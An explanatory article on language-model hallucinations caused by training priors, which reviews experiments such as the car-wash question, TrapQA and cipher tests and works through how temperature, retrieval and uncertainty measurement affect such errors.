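# Reducing language model hallucinations driven by training priors: lower temperature, retrieval and uncertainty measurement

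## How a language model's training can produce a false answer

A large language model writes text by predicting how a given text is likely to continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their answers are equally fluent whether true or false. Researchers call the false answers hallucinations, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as fluent, grammatical content that is factually wrong or unsupported by external evidence. Some hallucinations arise because the training text made a certain answer likely, and the model gives that answer against the evidence or without any. Developers commonly propose three remedies: sampling at a lower temperature, giving the model retrieved documents, and measuring its uncertainty so that software can flag or withhold doubtful answers.

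### Tokens and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into two or three. The model uses all the tokens so far (the user's question, any documents that came with it, and the part of the answer already written) to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

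Picking a token is called sampling. The model usually picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, so it picks a token with probability 0.2 about one time in five, and it can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token actually came next. This process doesn't distinguish true continuations from merely common ones. Common continuations are usually true, which is why models get so much right. Later rounds of training reward accurate and helpful answers, but they start from a model that the first round has already shaped.

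Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so one early token can determine the answer. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) show this in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* with a cipher that moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet. They asked Meta's Llama 3 to decode "jogjefm". The model decoded all seven letters of "infidel" correctly, one by one, but then wrote "infield" as its final answer. It had produced the more common token "in" instead of "inf", the first token of "infidel", and continued with "field".

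### What the word "hallucination" covers

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. With general-purpose chat models, the word came to mean fluent statements that are wrong about the world. The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have also changed. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a newer scheme in which "intrinsic" means unsupported by the prompt and "extrinsic" means unsupported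 by the training data. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is extrinsic under the old scheme and intrinsic under the new one.

Researchers also disagree on whether a hesitant wrong answer counts as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four said they had done so in their own work. A figure such as "40% fewer hallucinations" therefore means little without knowing which errors the researchers counted, so a narrower term is more useful here.

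### The training prior and the odds

The training prior is the probability that a model gives an answer because of its training, before the evidence in the prompt has any effect. A prior-driven error is a false answer that the model gives because the training prior favoured it. (The longer name "prior-dominance hallucination" means the same thing.)

"Prior" is a term from statistics, and the statistics are worth a short detour. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two competing answers:

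posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times likelier one answer is than its rival before the evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be if that answer were true than if the rival were. Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 for a familiar answer, and the prompt then supplies evidence of 20 to 1 against it. Multiplying 99 by 1/20 gives odds of about 5 to 1 for the familiar answer, or a probability of about 83%. The evidence raises the rival's probability from 1% to 17%, but only evidence stronger than 99 to 1 would make the rival more likely. If the prior odds had been 9 to 1, the same evidence would have cut the familiar answer's probability to 31%.

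No one has shown that a language model carries out this multiplication. Zhang and colleagues present Bayesian inference as one way to understand such errors and say the mechanism behind them is unclear. The rule is best treated as a description of how answers change when the evidence changes, and that description can be compared with measurements.

### When a strong prior is a fault

The 83% is sound, and so is keeping the familiar answer, if that answer deserves odds of 99 to 1 and the evidence against it is worth no more than 20 to 1. Errors arise when the 99 reflects how often a phrase occurs in text rather than how well it fits the question, or when evidence that should be decisive gets too little weight.

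*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a case where the prior is arguably right. The input gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998, the true year. The paper classes this as an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicts the input. The answer helps a user who wanted to know when Google was founded, but not one who wanted a faithful summary of the document, mistakes included. Liu and colleagues handle such cases with a "conflict policy", a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. Without one, there is no way to decide whether the answer is a hallucination. In their example, a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might call that a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might not.

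Other tasks leave no room for a policy because the prompt determines the answer. If a prompt contains a row of 23 letter m's and asks how many there are, only one count is correct. The likelihood ratio against any other number is infinite and should outweigh any finite prior, so any influence from the prior is a fault. Zhang and colleagues found a strong influence in Llama 3. It was highly accurate when the true count was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, but scored 0% on most other lengths, even though the test questions were spread evenly from 1 to 100. By contrast, the answers to large multiplications are all so rare in ordinary text that the training prior hardly favours any of them, so errors there need another explanation.

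### Overridden evidence: the car-wash question

Prior-driven errors take two forms, and the remedies act differently on them. In one form, overridden evidence, the prompt or the model's own knowledge contains what the right answer requires. The best-known example, which spread on social media in February 2026, is the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car must be there. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) later used the example to motivate a set of tests called TrapQA. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that in a follow-up test of 53 models only five were right on every repetition. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% chose "drive", according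 to Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*.

Li and colleagues also tested seven models whose developers publish the internal numbers, so that they could read the exact probabilities. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded the logarithm of the odds of "walk" against "drive". Then they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs the car. In all seven models the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve and lay below it by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so a fixed likelihood ratio acting on a prior that varies with distance would produce a constant shift. For six of the seven models the shift was too small at short range. They still favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to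 driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, whereas they would have favoured driving at every distance if the need for the car had decided the answer.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It preferred walking only weakly, by about 2.5 to 1 even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so changing the odds by a factor of roughly 12 was enough to make it favour driving by about 5 to 1. A correct answer to the car-wash question is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken the car into account.

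To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and so changes the right answer. A model that always answers "drive" gets one scenario in each such pair wrong. All ten models tested chose the more demanding option in 12% to 39% of the trials where nothing required it, compared with 10% for human raters. The models also still missed the requirement in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. The versions available in July 2026 got 73% of these cases right when the requirement applied, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of hidden requirement. Li and colleagues make claims only about the models' behaviour, not about the computation inside them.

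Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that contain a practical impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, along with numbers that invite a calculation. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected questions for their ability to cause failures, so this rate is not a guide to ordinary use. They then took cases in which a model had identified the obstacle but planned the task anyway, and asked about the obstacle without the surrounding task. The models often supplied the relevant fact. This is decent evidence that a model can have knowledge without using it to determine its answer, but it comes from cases where the model had already shown some sign of having that knowledge. It is weaker evidence about answers in which the obstacle never came up.

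### Filled gaps

A filled gap is a prior-driven error in which the model lacks a fact and supplies a typical-sounding one. For example, the birthplace of an obscure nineteenth-century Portuguese engineer may appear nowhere in the training text. The model still assigns probabilities to the next token, and most of the probability will go to Lisbon and Porto because sentences about Portuguese engineers often continue that way. "Lisbon" may be right, but the model has no evidence to weigh, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The better response is abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance, but the model is unlikely to learn this from biographies, which seldom follow "was born in" with "I don't know".

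The same false answer can be either a filled gap or overridden evidence, so readers can't tell which it is from the wording. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. If the model's training text ends before the announcement, the answer is a filled gap, and Murakami is a likely guess because newspapers had listed him among the favourites for years. If the training text includes reports of Fosse's prize and the model can name him when asked in another way, the answer is overridden evidence.

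Kim and colleagues test that last condition by rephrasing the question and changing the instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, which corresponds closely to overridden evidence. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation, which is close to a filled gap. The match is imperfect. One more rephrasing could always turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on the knowledge that is out of reach. Questions with two possible answers, such as walk or drive, carry the opposite risk, because a lucky guess would be counted as knowledge.

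### Two errors that look similar

A sampling slip is a false answer drawn by chance even though the model gives the true answer the highest probability. If the true answer, "drive", has a probability of 0.7 and "walk" has 0.3, about three runs in ten will give the wrong answer. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-5 answered "drive" in seven runs out of ten, which is consistent with sampling slips, while 33 of the 53 models answered "walk" every time. Ten runs are too few to estimate a probability precisely, but sampling slips can't plausibly explain ten wrong answers in a row.

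A model can also give a false answer because it accepts a false claim in the prompt. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who states that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital, but the model answers "Freedstadt". The model has partly filled a gap by inventing a name, but it goes wrong mainly by giving the user's claim too much weight. This is the reverse of overridden evidence, so making a model defer more to its prompt can reduce that error while causing more errors of this kind.

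### Strong priors in human perception

Psychologists first used the word "hallucination" for perceptions of things that are not there, and some of them also attribute hallucinations to overly strong priors. Corlett, Horga and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations and Strong Priors*, review experiments in which such priors produced hallucinations in healthy people. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes one design, in which participants see a checkerboard together with a faint tone until they associate the two, and the experimenters then omit the tone increasingly often. All participants confidently reported some tones that were not played, and those with a history of clinically significant hallucinations did so far more often. Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, had 100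 healthy adults listen to distorted words, and found that the wrong guesses of hallucination-prone listeners had more influence on what they then reported hearing. The account has critics, and in the modelling study *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, the simplest version of a strong prior, an observer who is slow to learn from new evidence, failed the study's criteria. The comparison with language models holds for how priors and evidence combine mathematically, but not much further. A hallucinating person has a false experience, whereas a model produces a false sentence. Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, adds that people can check one sense against another or turn on a light, while a language model has only text to go on. When a model fills a gap in its knowledge, the result is more like confabulation, the clinical term for false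 stories that cover a gap in memory, but Kim and colleagues, who borrow the term, note that the mechanisms in people and models are fundamentally different.

### Where the three remedies act

Lowering the temperature changes how an answer is drawn from the probabilities the model has already computed, making the likeliest answers even more likely to be chosen. This directly reduces sampling slips. In the worked example, however, the familiar answer is already the likeliest, at 83%, so a lower temperature makes the model more likely to choose it.

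Retrieval augmentation searches a collection for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. If the model would otherwise guess, the documents can supply the missing fact. When the model already has the evidence but its prior outweighs that evidence, a retrieved document adds to the likelihood ratio, and the answer changes only if the addition is large enough to overcome the prior.

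Uncertainty measurement helps decide whether to show an answer, without changing the model's input or how its words are sampled. It estimates how reliable the answer is, for instance by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much its replies vary. The software then shows the answer, flags it or withholds it. If a model gives someone's birthplace as Lisbon, Porto and Coimbra on three attempts, the answer is easy to flag. But the replies of the 33 models that said "walk" ten times out of ten had no variation to detect.

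## Experiments that separate prior-driven errors from missing knowledge

Researchers need a comparison to tell whether a model that answered wrongly lacked a fact or failed to use it, because the wording of the answer does not show which. For example, they can give the model a version of the same task whose answer is more common, or ask it separately about the fact it seems to have missed.

### Common and rare answers to the same task

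The approach goes back to McCoy and colleagues' *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which started from Bayes' rule. Only one text fits a coded message, so if a model could estimate the fit exactly, it would not matter how common that text is. A neural network's estimate is never exact, so several candidate texts keep some probability, and the prior affects which one the model chooses. A model should therefore do better when the right answer is a common text, even if the task has a fixed procedure.

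McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 11 tasks in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode sentences in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When it had to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. Random sampling did not cause these errors, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely token every time.

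Wrong answers can help show whether a prior overrode evidence or filled a gap. The researchers took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with an unlikely but grammatical one, and encoded the result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the ordinary sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. In one case GPT-4 wrote that names were "changed for security reasons" where the message had "chanted". It had decoded the rest of the sentence, so the prior overrode the evidence. On ciphers that GPT-4 could hardly decode at all, its answers were often famous quotations, including one from *Hamlet*. Those errors are closer to filled gaps, because the model got little out of the message and the prior supplied nearly everything.

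Errors from missing knowledge show a different pattern. Nobody can work out a public figure's birthday from the name alone. McCoy and colleagues found that accuracy on this task depended heavily on how common the name was in text, and therefore on how much the model had likely read about that person. On most of the other tasks they checked, the probability of the input made little or no difference.

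### Inside Llama 3

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues tested three of these tasks on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, whose internal values they could inspect. The model had to count identical letters, decode a shift cipher, and form acronyms from the first letters of listed words ("Counter Affairs Trigram" gives "CAT"). When counting, it favoured multiples of ten, and most numbers never appeared among its answers. In the other two tasks, it did better on common words than on uncommon ones. As controls, the researchers used two tasks whose answers are all rare in ordinary text: multiplying three-digit numbers, and writing out a letter a set number of times.

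The researchers then looked for the prior inside Llama 3, which processes text in 32 successive layers. They used the logit lens, a technique that treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last and shows which tokens would be most likely at that point. To measure the prior, they had the model guess the decoded word before it had seen the coded one. They then checked at each layer whether the ranking of possible answers to the real question resembled the ranking in that guess. In most layers, the two rankings were similar on either all questions or none, which suggests that the prior enters at particular stages.

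That is a correlation, and direct interventions did not confirm it. Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's internal numbers that controls whether it follows the prompt or its prior. Adjusting that direction lowered Llama 3's scores to 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms. Removing a direction linked to token frequency raised the counting score to 19.8% but lowered the acronym score to 6.7%. Two other changes worked much better.

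| Version of Llama 3 | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Told not to rely on its prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned, best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The second row shows the result of adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. This instruction contains no information about how many letters are in the list, so a model that counts four times as well after reading it must already have been able to do much of the counting. It is less clear whether the instruction worked by weakening the prior, because an instruction to take more care might also have helped, and the comparison is only with the original prompt.

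Instructions can also raise a model's score without improving its judgment. Li and colleagues found a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden requirement, like the one in the car wash question, but did not make the model better at telling when such a requirement applied. The model could have gained those points by choosing the more demanding option more often. This objection applies less to the counting result, because a model that merely avoided multiples of ten would still have to find the right number.

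Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a small set of examples, here between 2,000 and 8,000. The researchers kept every test answer out of the training examples. If a test question had the answer 43, no training example did, so the model could not have memorized it. After fine-tuning, the spikes at multiples of ten disappeared and counting accuracy fell as the lists got longer, as one would expect if the model sometimes made mistakes while counting.

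Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the information and that fine-tuning removed the influence of the prior. Fine-tuning may instead have taught the model the tasks. Keeping the training and test answers separate rules out memorized answers but not a newly learned procedure, and taking the first letter of each word is easy to learn. The researchers reply that the controls improved much less, which gives their conclusion some support, though multiplication may simply be harder to teach. As a more direct test, they trained probes, small networks that try to read the answer from the model's internal numbers, but the probes' accuracy dropped to 0% on answers they had not seen in training. The evidence for hidden knowledge is therefore good for counting and acronyms, where a single sentence in the prompt produced much of the gain, and weaker for the cipher, where nearly all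 of the gain came from training.

### Reasoning models and altered puzzles

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that models which write out their steps on shift ciphers remain sensitive to the probability of the answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found the same sensitivity in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. The model did much better than its predecessors, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it generated more tokens on the unlikely ones. Accuracy alone can hide such an effect. For example, o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter task, which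 is rarer.

Newer models largely avoid the simplest of these failures. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models answered 80.3% of letter-counting questions correctly without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. The test had only five different questions, too few to show whether the remaining errors favoured common numbers.

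For current models, altered puzzles are more revealing. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right, so the altered riddles were not unfair.

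The researchers also measured how well each model remembered each riddle by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the more likely it was to fail the altered version. Few other experiments link an error so closely to what a model learned in training. But the researchers tested all nine models with extended reasoning turned off.

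Earlier tests of reasoning models suggest that more reasoning does not reliably prevent prior-driven errors. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found that the performance of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini often fell by more than 60% on subtly changed elementary problems, and that long thinking did not seem to help. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A model without reasoning correctly answered that the population stays constant. The reasoning model dismissed that interpretation as trivial, treated the pair as temporarily infertile and produced the usual Fibonacci growth. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 famous logic puzzles and found that they also substituted the familiar puzzle for the altered one.

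*Recitation over Reasoning* acknowledges a weakness in such tests. A model may treat the changed detail as a typo and answer the question the user seems to have meant, which would be the right response if the user had mistyped. That explanation doesn't fit the rabbit example, because "permanently infertile" is not a plausible typo.

### TrapQA: asking for the fact separately

The puzzles show that a familiar answer can displace the right one, but not whether the model had the fact it needed. Hu and colleagues designed TrapQA to check this. They selected pairs of scientists with very similar careers from 9,090 Wikipedia profiles. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. In a typical question, the model reads about a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal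 Society but never won a Nobel Prize, and must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. The researchers also asked the model, in separate conversations, whether each man had won the prize.

They put 2,925 such questions to four models, each at two levels of reasoning, without web access. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. The last two columns of the table show how many of the errors the model made despite answering both separate questions correctly.

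| Model | Errors, low reasoning | Errors, high reasoning | Both facts right, low | Both facts right, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 60.7% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 57.6% | 53.0% |

In six of the eight configurations, most errors came from models that could state both relevant facts. At most 5.5% of errors came from complete ignorance, where the model got both separate answers wrong. When the researchers put the two scientists' full profiles in the prompt, six configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. The models could compare two profiles they were given, but they often failed to recall the decisive fact and apply it when the question only implied that it was needed.

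These shares probably overstate what the models knew, because the separate questions had yes-or-no answers. A model that knows one fact and guesses the other will get both right about half the time. In the worst case, whenever a model got exactly one answer right, it was guessing on the other. An equal number of the cases credited with both facts would then include a lucky guess, and these would produce about as many errors as the cases with one right answer. This would explain 266 of the 424 errors that Claude made at low reasoning when it apparently knew both facts, and could explain all 66 at high reasoning. For Gemini at high reasoning, it would explain only 18 of 74. The true correction is smaller, because many wrong answers will have come from false beliefs rather than guesses. Still, the evidence for unused knowledge is strongest for Gemini, which made the fewest errors and also helped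 to write the questions.

### The everyday questions

TrapQA also contains 500 everyday choices in the style of the car-wash question. In one, an inspector is waiting to test a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer over or walk there without it. Hu and colleagues drew the tempting wrong answers from a database of word associations. They had GPT write the scenarios and Claude proofread them, then filtered out weak ones by hand. DeepSeek got 36.4% wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. On 211 of the 500 questions, at least one model answered wrong.

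The information needed is in the prompt or is common knowledge, so a wrong answer is good evidence that something overrode that information. We can conclude less from a right answer, because the set has no matching scenarios with the requirement removed. In the paired test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 got every question right when a hidden requirement applied, the best score among ten models, but it fell to fourth place once they also counted the versions where the requirement did not apply.

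### What TrapQA's theorem proves

Hu and colleagues support their tests with a theorem about why a common association wins. In their account, a prompt brings up a cue, such as "50 metres" or "car wash", and the cue leads to a way of answering. Together these form a path. The theorem compares a shortcut path, which was more frequent in training, with the path to the right answer:

odds of the shortcut answer ≳ ratio of the paths' training frequencies × ratio of their confidence in their own answers

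Here ≳ means "at least roughly". The first ratio is at least 1 because a shortcut is by definition the more frequent path, and the second is at least 1 by assumption. The shortcut answer is therefore at least about as likely as the right one, even when the prompt contains decisive evidence.

The proof also assumes that once the prompt has brought up the two cues, nothing else in it shifts the balance between them. In Bayes' rule, this sets the likelihood ratio to 1, so the odds in the earlier worked example would stay at 99 to 1 instead of falling to about 5 to 1. A model that gives the evidence no weight will follow its prior. We still need an explanation of why the model gives the evidence no weight, because the theorem comes close to assuming that it does.

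Hu and colleagues reply that the assumption applies when the two cues rarely appeared together in training, so the model never learned how one should affect the other. Where they did appear together, the assumption fails because the model can use the prompt to determine which cue matters, and the error may not occur. This reply is reasonable, and it predicts that errors should be concentrated where the competing cues rarely appear in the same training text. Anyone with access to a model's training data could check this, but Hu and colleagues tested commercial models whose training data they could not see, so the prediction remains untested.

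They also give a weaker version that lets the evidence count up to a limit. If the prompt can raise or lower the weight of any path by a factor of at most 10, it can change the odds between two paths by a factor of at most 100, so a shortcut more than 100 times as frequent as the other path will still be more likely. This version is more believable because it fits Li and colleagues' car-wash measurements, in which the need for the car shifted the odds in every model, but usually by too little to change the answer at short distances. They measured the odds between answers rather than hidden paths, so their results don't refute the stronger assumption outright, but it looks much more like the evidence counts too little than that it doesn't count at all.

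Hu and colleagues checked the effect of frequency in TrapQA only indirectly, using the length, views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page to measure fame. In all eight configurations, models failed less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Claude's error rate at low reasoning was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% otherwise. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply preferred names they had seen often. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, post or field rather than fame in general. It is also likely that models know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily, in which case some of the remaining errors would be due to missing knowledge.

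### From constructed tests to ordinary questions

The evidence on commercial models is only behavioural. Researchers can show that an answer changes with its familiarity, or that a model states a fact in one conversation and fails to use it in another, but they can't show what happened inside the model. The evidence about mechanism comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues' work on one small model, and they have not shown that the layers that track the prior cause the errors.

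The error rates don't show how often models make this error in ordinary use either, because researchers designed these questions to elicit it. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected models to make mistakes, and TrapQA uses only the most easily confused pairs of scientists. The error also occurs with other subjects. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 11.4% of 1,500 similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, which is close to its error rate on scientists. All of these questions supplied two candidates, and Hu and colleagues exclude open-ended invention from their claims. TrapQA therefore provides little evidence about filled gaps, where a model has no candidates to choose from and no fact to recall.

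## What lowering the temperature does, and what it has been measured to do

McCoy and colleagues ran their cipher tests at a temperature of zero, and GPT-4 still turned unlikely messages into likely ones, so lowering the temperature does not eliminate prior-driven errors. Developers often lower it anyway when they want factual answers, because it means changing only one setting and takes no extra computing. Whether it helps depends on which answer the model already gives the highest probability.

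### The formula

A model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T divides each score beforehand:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the division changes nothing, so the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Lowering T below 1 widens the gaps between scores and makes the leading tokens more probable, while raising it above 1 narrows the gaps. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually picks the most likely token every time. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) uses T = 0.0001, which has practically the same effect.

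Dividing the formula for one token by the formula for another cancels the sum and leaves a simple rule:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Setting T to 0.5 therefore squares the odds between any two candidates. Odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, and odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1. Setting T to 2 takes the square root of the odds. No setting reverses which of two candidates is more likely.

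Suppose a model answers a question with a single token and assigns a probability of 30% to the true answer, 60% to one false answer and 10% to another. Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.09, 0.36 and 0.01, and then divides each square by their sum, 0.46. The true answer falls from 30% to about 20%, and the leading false answer rises from 60% to about 78%.

| Temperature | True answer | Leading false answer | Other false answer |
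|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 47% | 19% |
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 94% | under 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. The true answer gains only three percentage points at T = 2 and never rises above 34%, because higher temperatures push all three answers towards an equal third. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense in any given place, and a higher temperature makes these more likely too. A token with a probability of 90% falls to 75% at T = 2 if there is only one alternative, but to 23% if 100 alternatives share the other 10% equally.

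When the true answer is the second most likely, lowering the temperature can at first raise its probability. Suppose that at T = 1 the leading false answer has 40%, the true answer has 35%, and 25 other false answers have 1% each. At T = 0.5 the 25 other answers almost disappear, and the true answer rises to 43%. Its probability then falls as the temperature drops further, reaching zero at T = 0, so a moderate temperature is best for a question like this one.

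### Tokens and whole answers

The odds rule applies exactly to single tokens, but most answers take several. Suppose a model asked to name a city would answer "Oakland" 40% of the time, "San Diego" 31% and "San Jose" 29%. "Oakland" is the most likely complete answer, but "San" is the most likely first token, at 60%, so at T = 0 the model writes "San" and then "Diego". At T = 0.5 the chance of "Oakland" falls from 40% to 31%.

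Setting the temperature to zero therefore guarantees only the most likely next token at each step, not the most likely answer overall. In Llama 3's "infield" error, a common first token similarly led the model away from a word it had already decoded.

### Why the prior keeps its advantage

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, and raising a product to a power raises both of its factors to that power:

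(posterior odds)^(1/T) = (prior odds)^(1/T) × (likelihood ratio)^(1/T)

In the earlier example, prior odds of 99 to 1 and contrary evidence of 20 to 1 left the familiar answer at about 5 to 1, or 83%. At T = 0.5, the evidence counts as 400 to 1 and the prior as 9,801 to 1, so the odds for the familiar answer rise to about 24.5 to 1, or 96%. At T = 2, they would fall to about 2.2 to 1, or 69%, which still favours the familiar answer. In logarithms, the evidence has about 65% of the prior's weight at every temperature, because T divides both terms.

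In the car-wash measurements by Li and colleagues, a model switched to driving at the distance where its log odds crossed zero. Lowering the temperature moves the log odds further from zero on both sides of that distance but doesn't change where they cross. We can therefore predict that a model that switches at 500 metres at T = 1 would also switch at 500 metres at T = 0.1, but more abruptly.

A method changes the balance between the prior and the evidence only if it affects them differently. For example, a retrieved document can strengthen the evidence, and contrastive decoding can weaken the prior by comparing the model's probabilities with and without a document.

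### Two premises behind the advice

The argument for a low temperature depends on two premises, that false answers are improbable and appear only when sampling selects something other than the model's most probable answer, and that the most probable answer is true. If both hold, always selecting the most probable answer removes every error.

An experiment with GPT-4o shows what happens when the premises hold and when they fail. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy Using a Leading Large Language Model* (Jarrett, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on four emergency cases from a training course for doctors. The course is behind a login, so the model is less likely to have been trained on them. The researchers asked for three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. They ran each case 250 times at each of five temperatures, both with and without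 the physical examination findings. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was correct at the lowest and highest temperatures. The averages for the runs without findings are calculated from the four cases.

| Case | With findings, T = 0 | With findings, T = 1 | Without findings, T = 0 | Without findings, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
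| Cryptococcal meningitis | 100% | 88.8% | 100% | 82.8% |
| Myxedema coma | 100% | 98.4% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Ascending cholangitis | 100% | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 100% | 89.4% | 50% | 48.0% |

When GPT-4o was given the examination findings, its most likely diagnosis was right in all four cases. Every error came from sampling a less likely diagnosis, and lowering the temperature removed them all. The improvement was largest for ascending cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, where nearly three in ten first diagnoses were wrong at T = 1.

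Without the findings, the model's most frequent diagnosis was wrong in two of the four cases. In myxedema coma, a crisis caused by severe lack of thyroid hormone, the missing findings included dry skin and swollen legs, and GPT-4o ranked another diagnosis first all 250 times at T = 0. In these errors, the model seems to have filled gaps in the evidence by relying more on what is usual. Lowering the temperature helped with meningitis and hurt slightly with myxedema coma, so the average barely changed.

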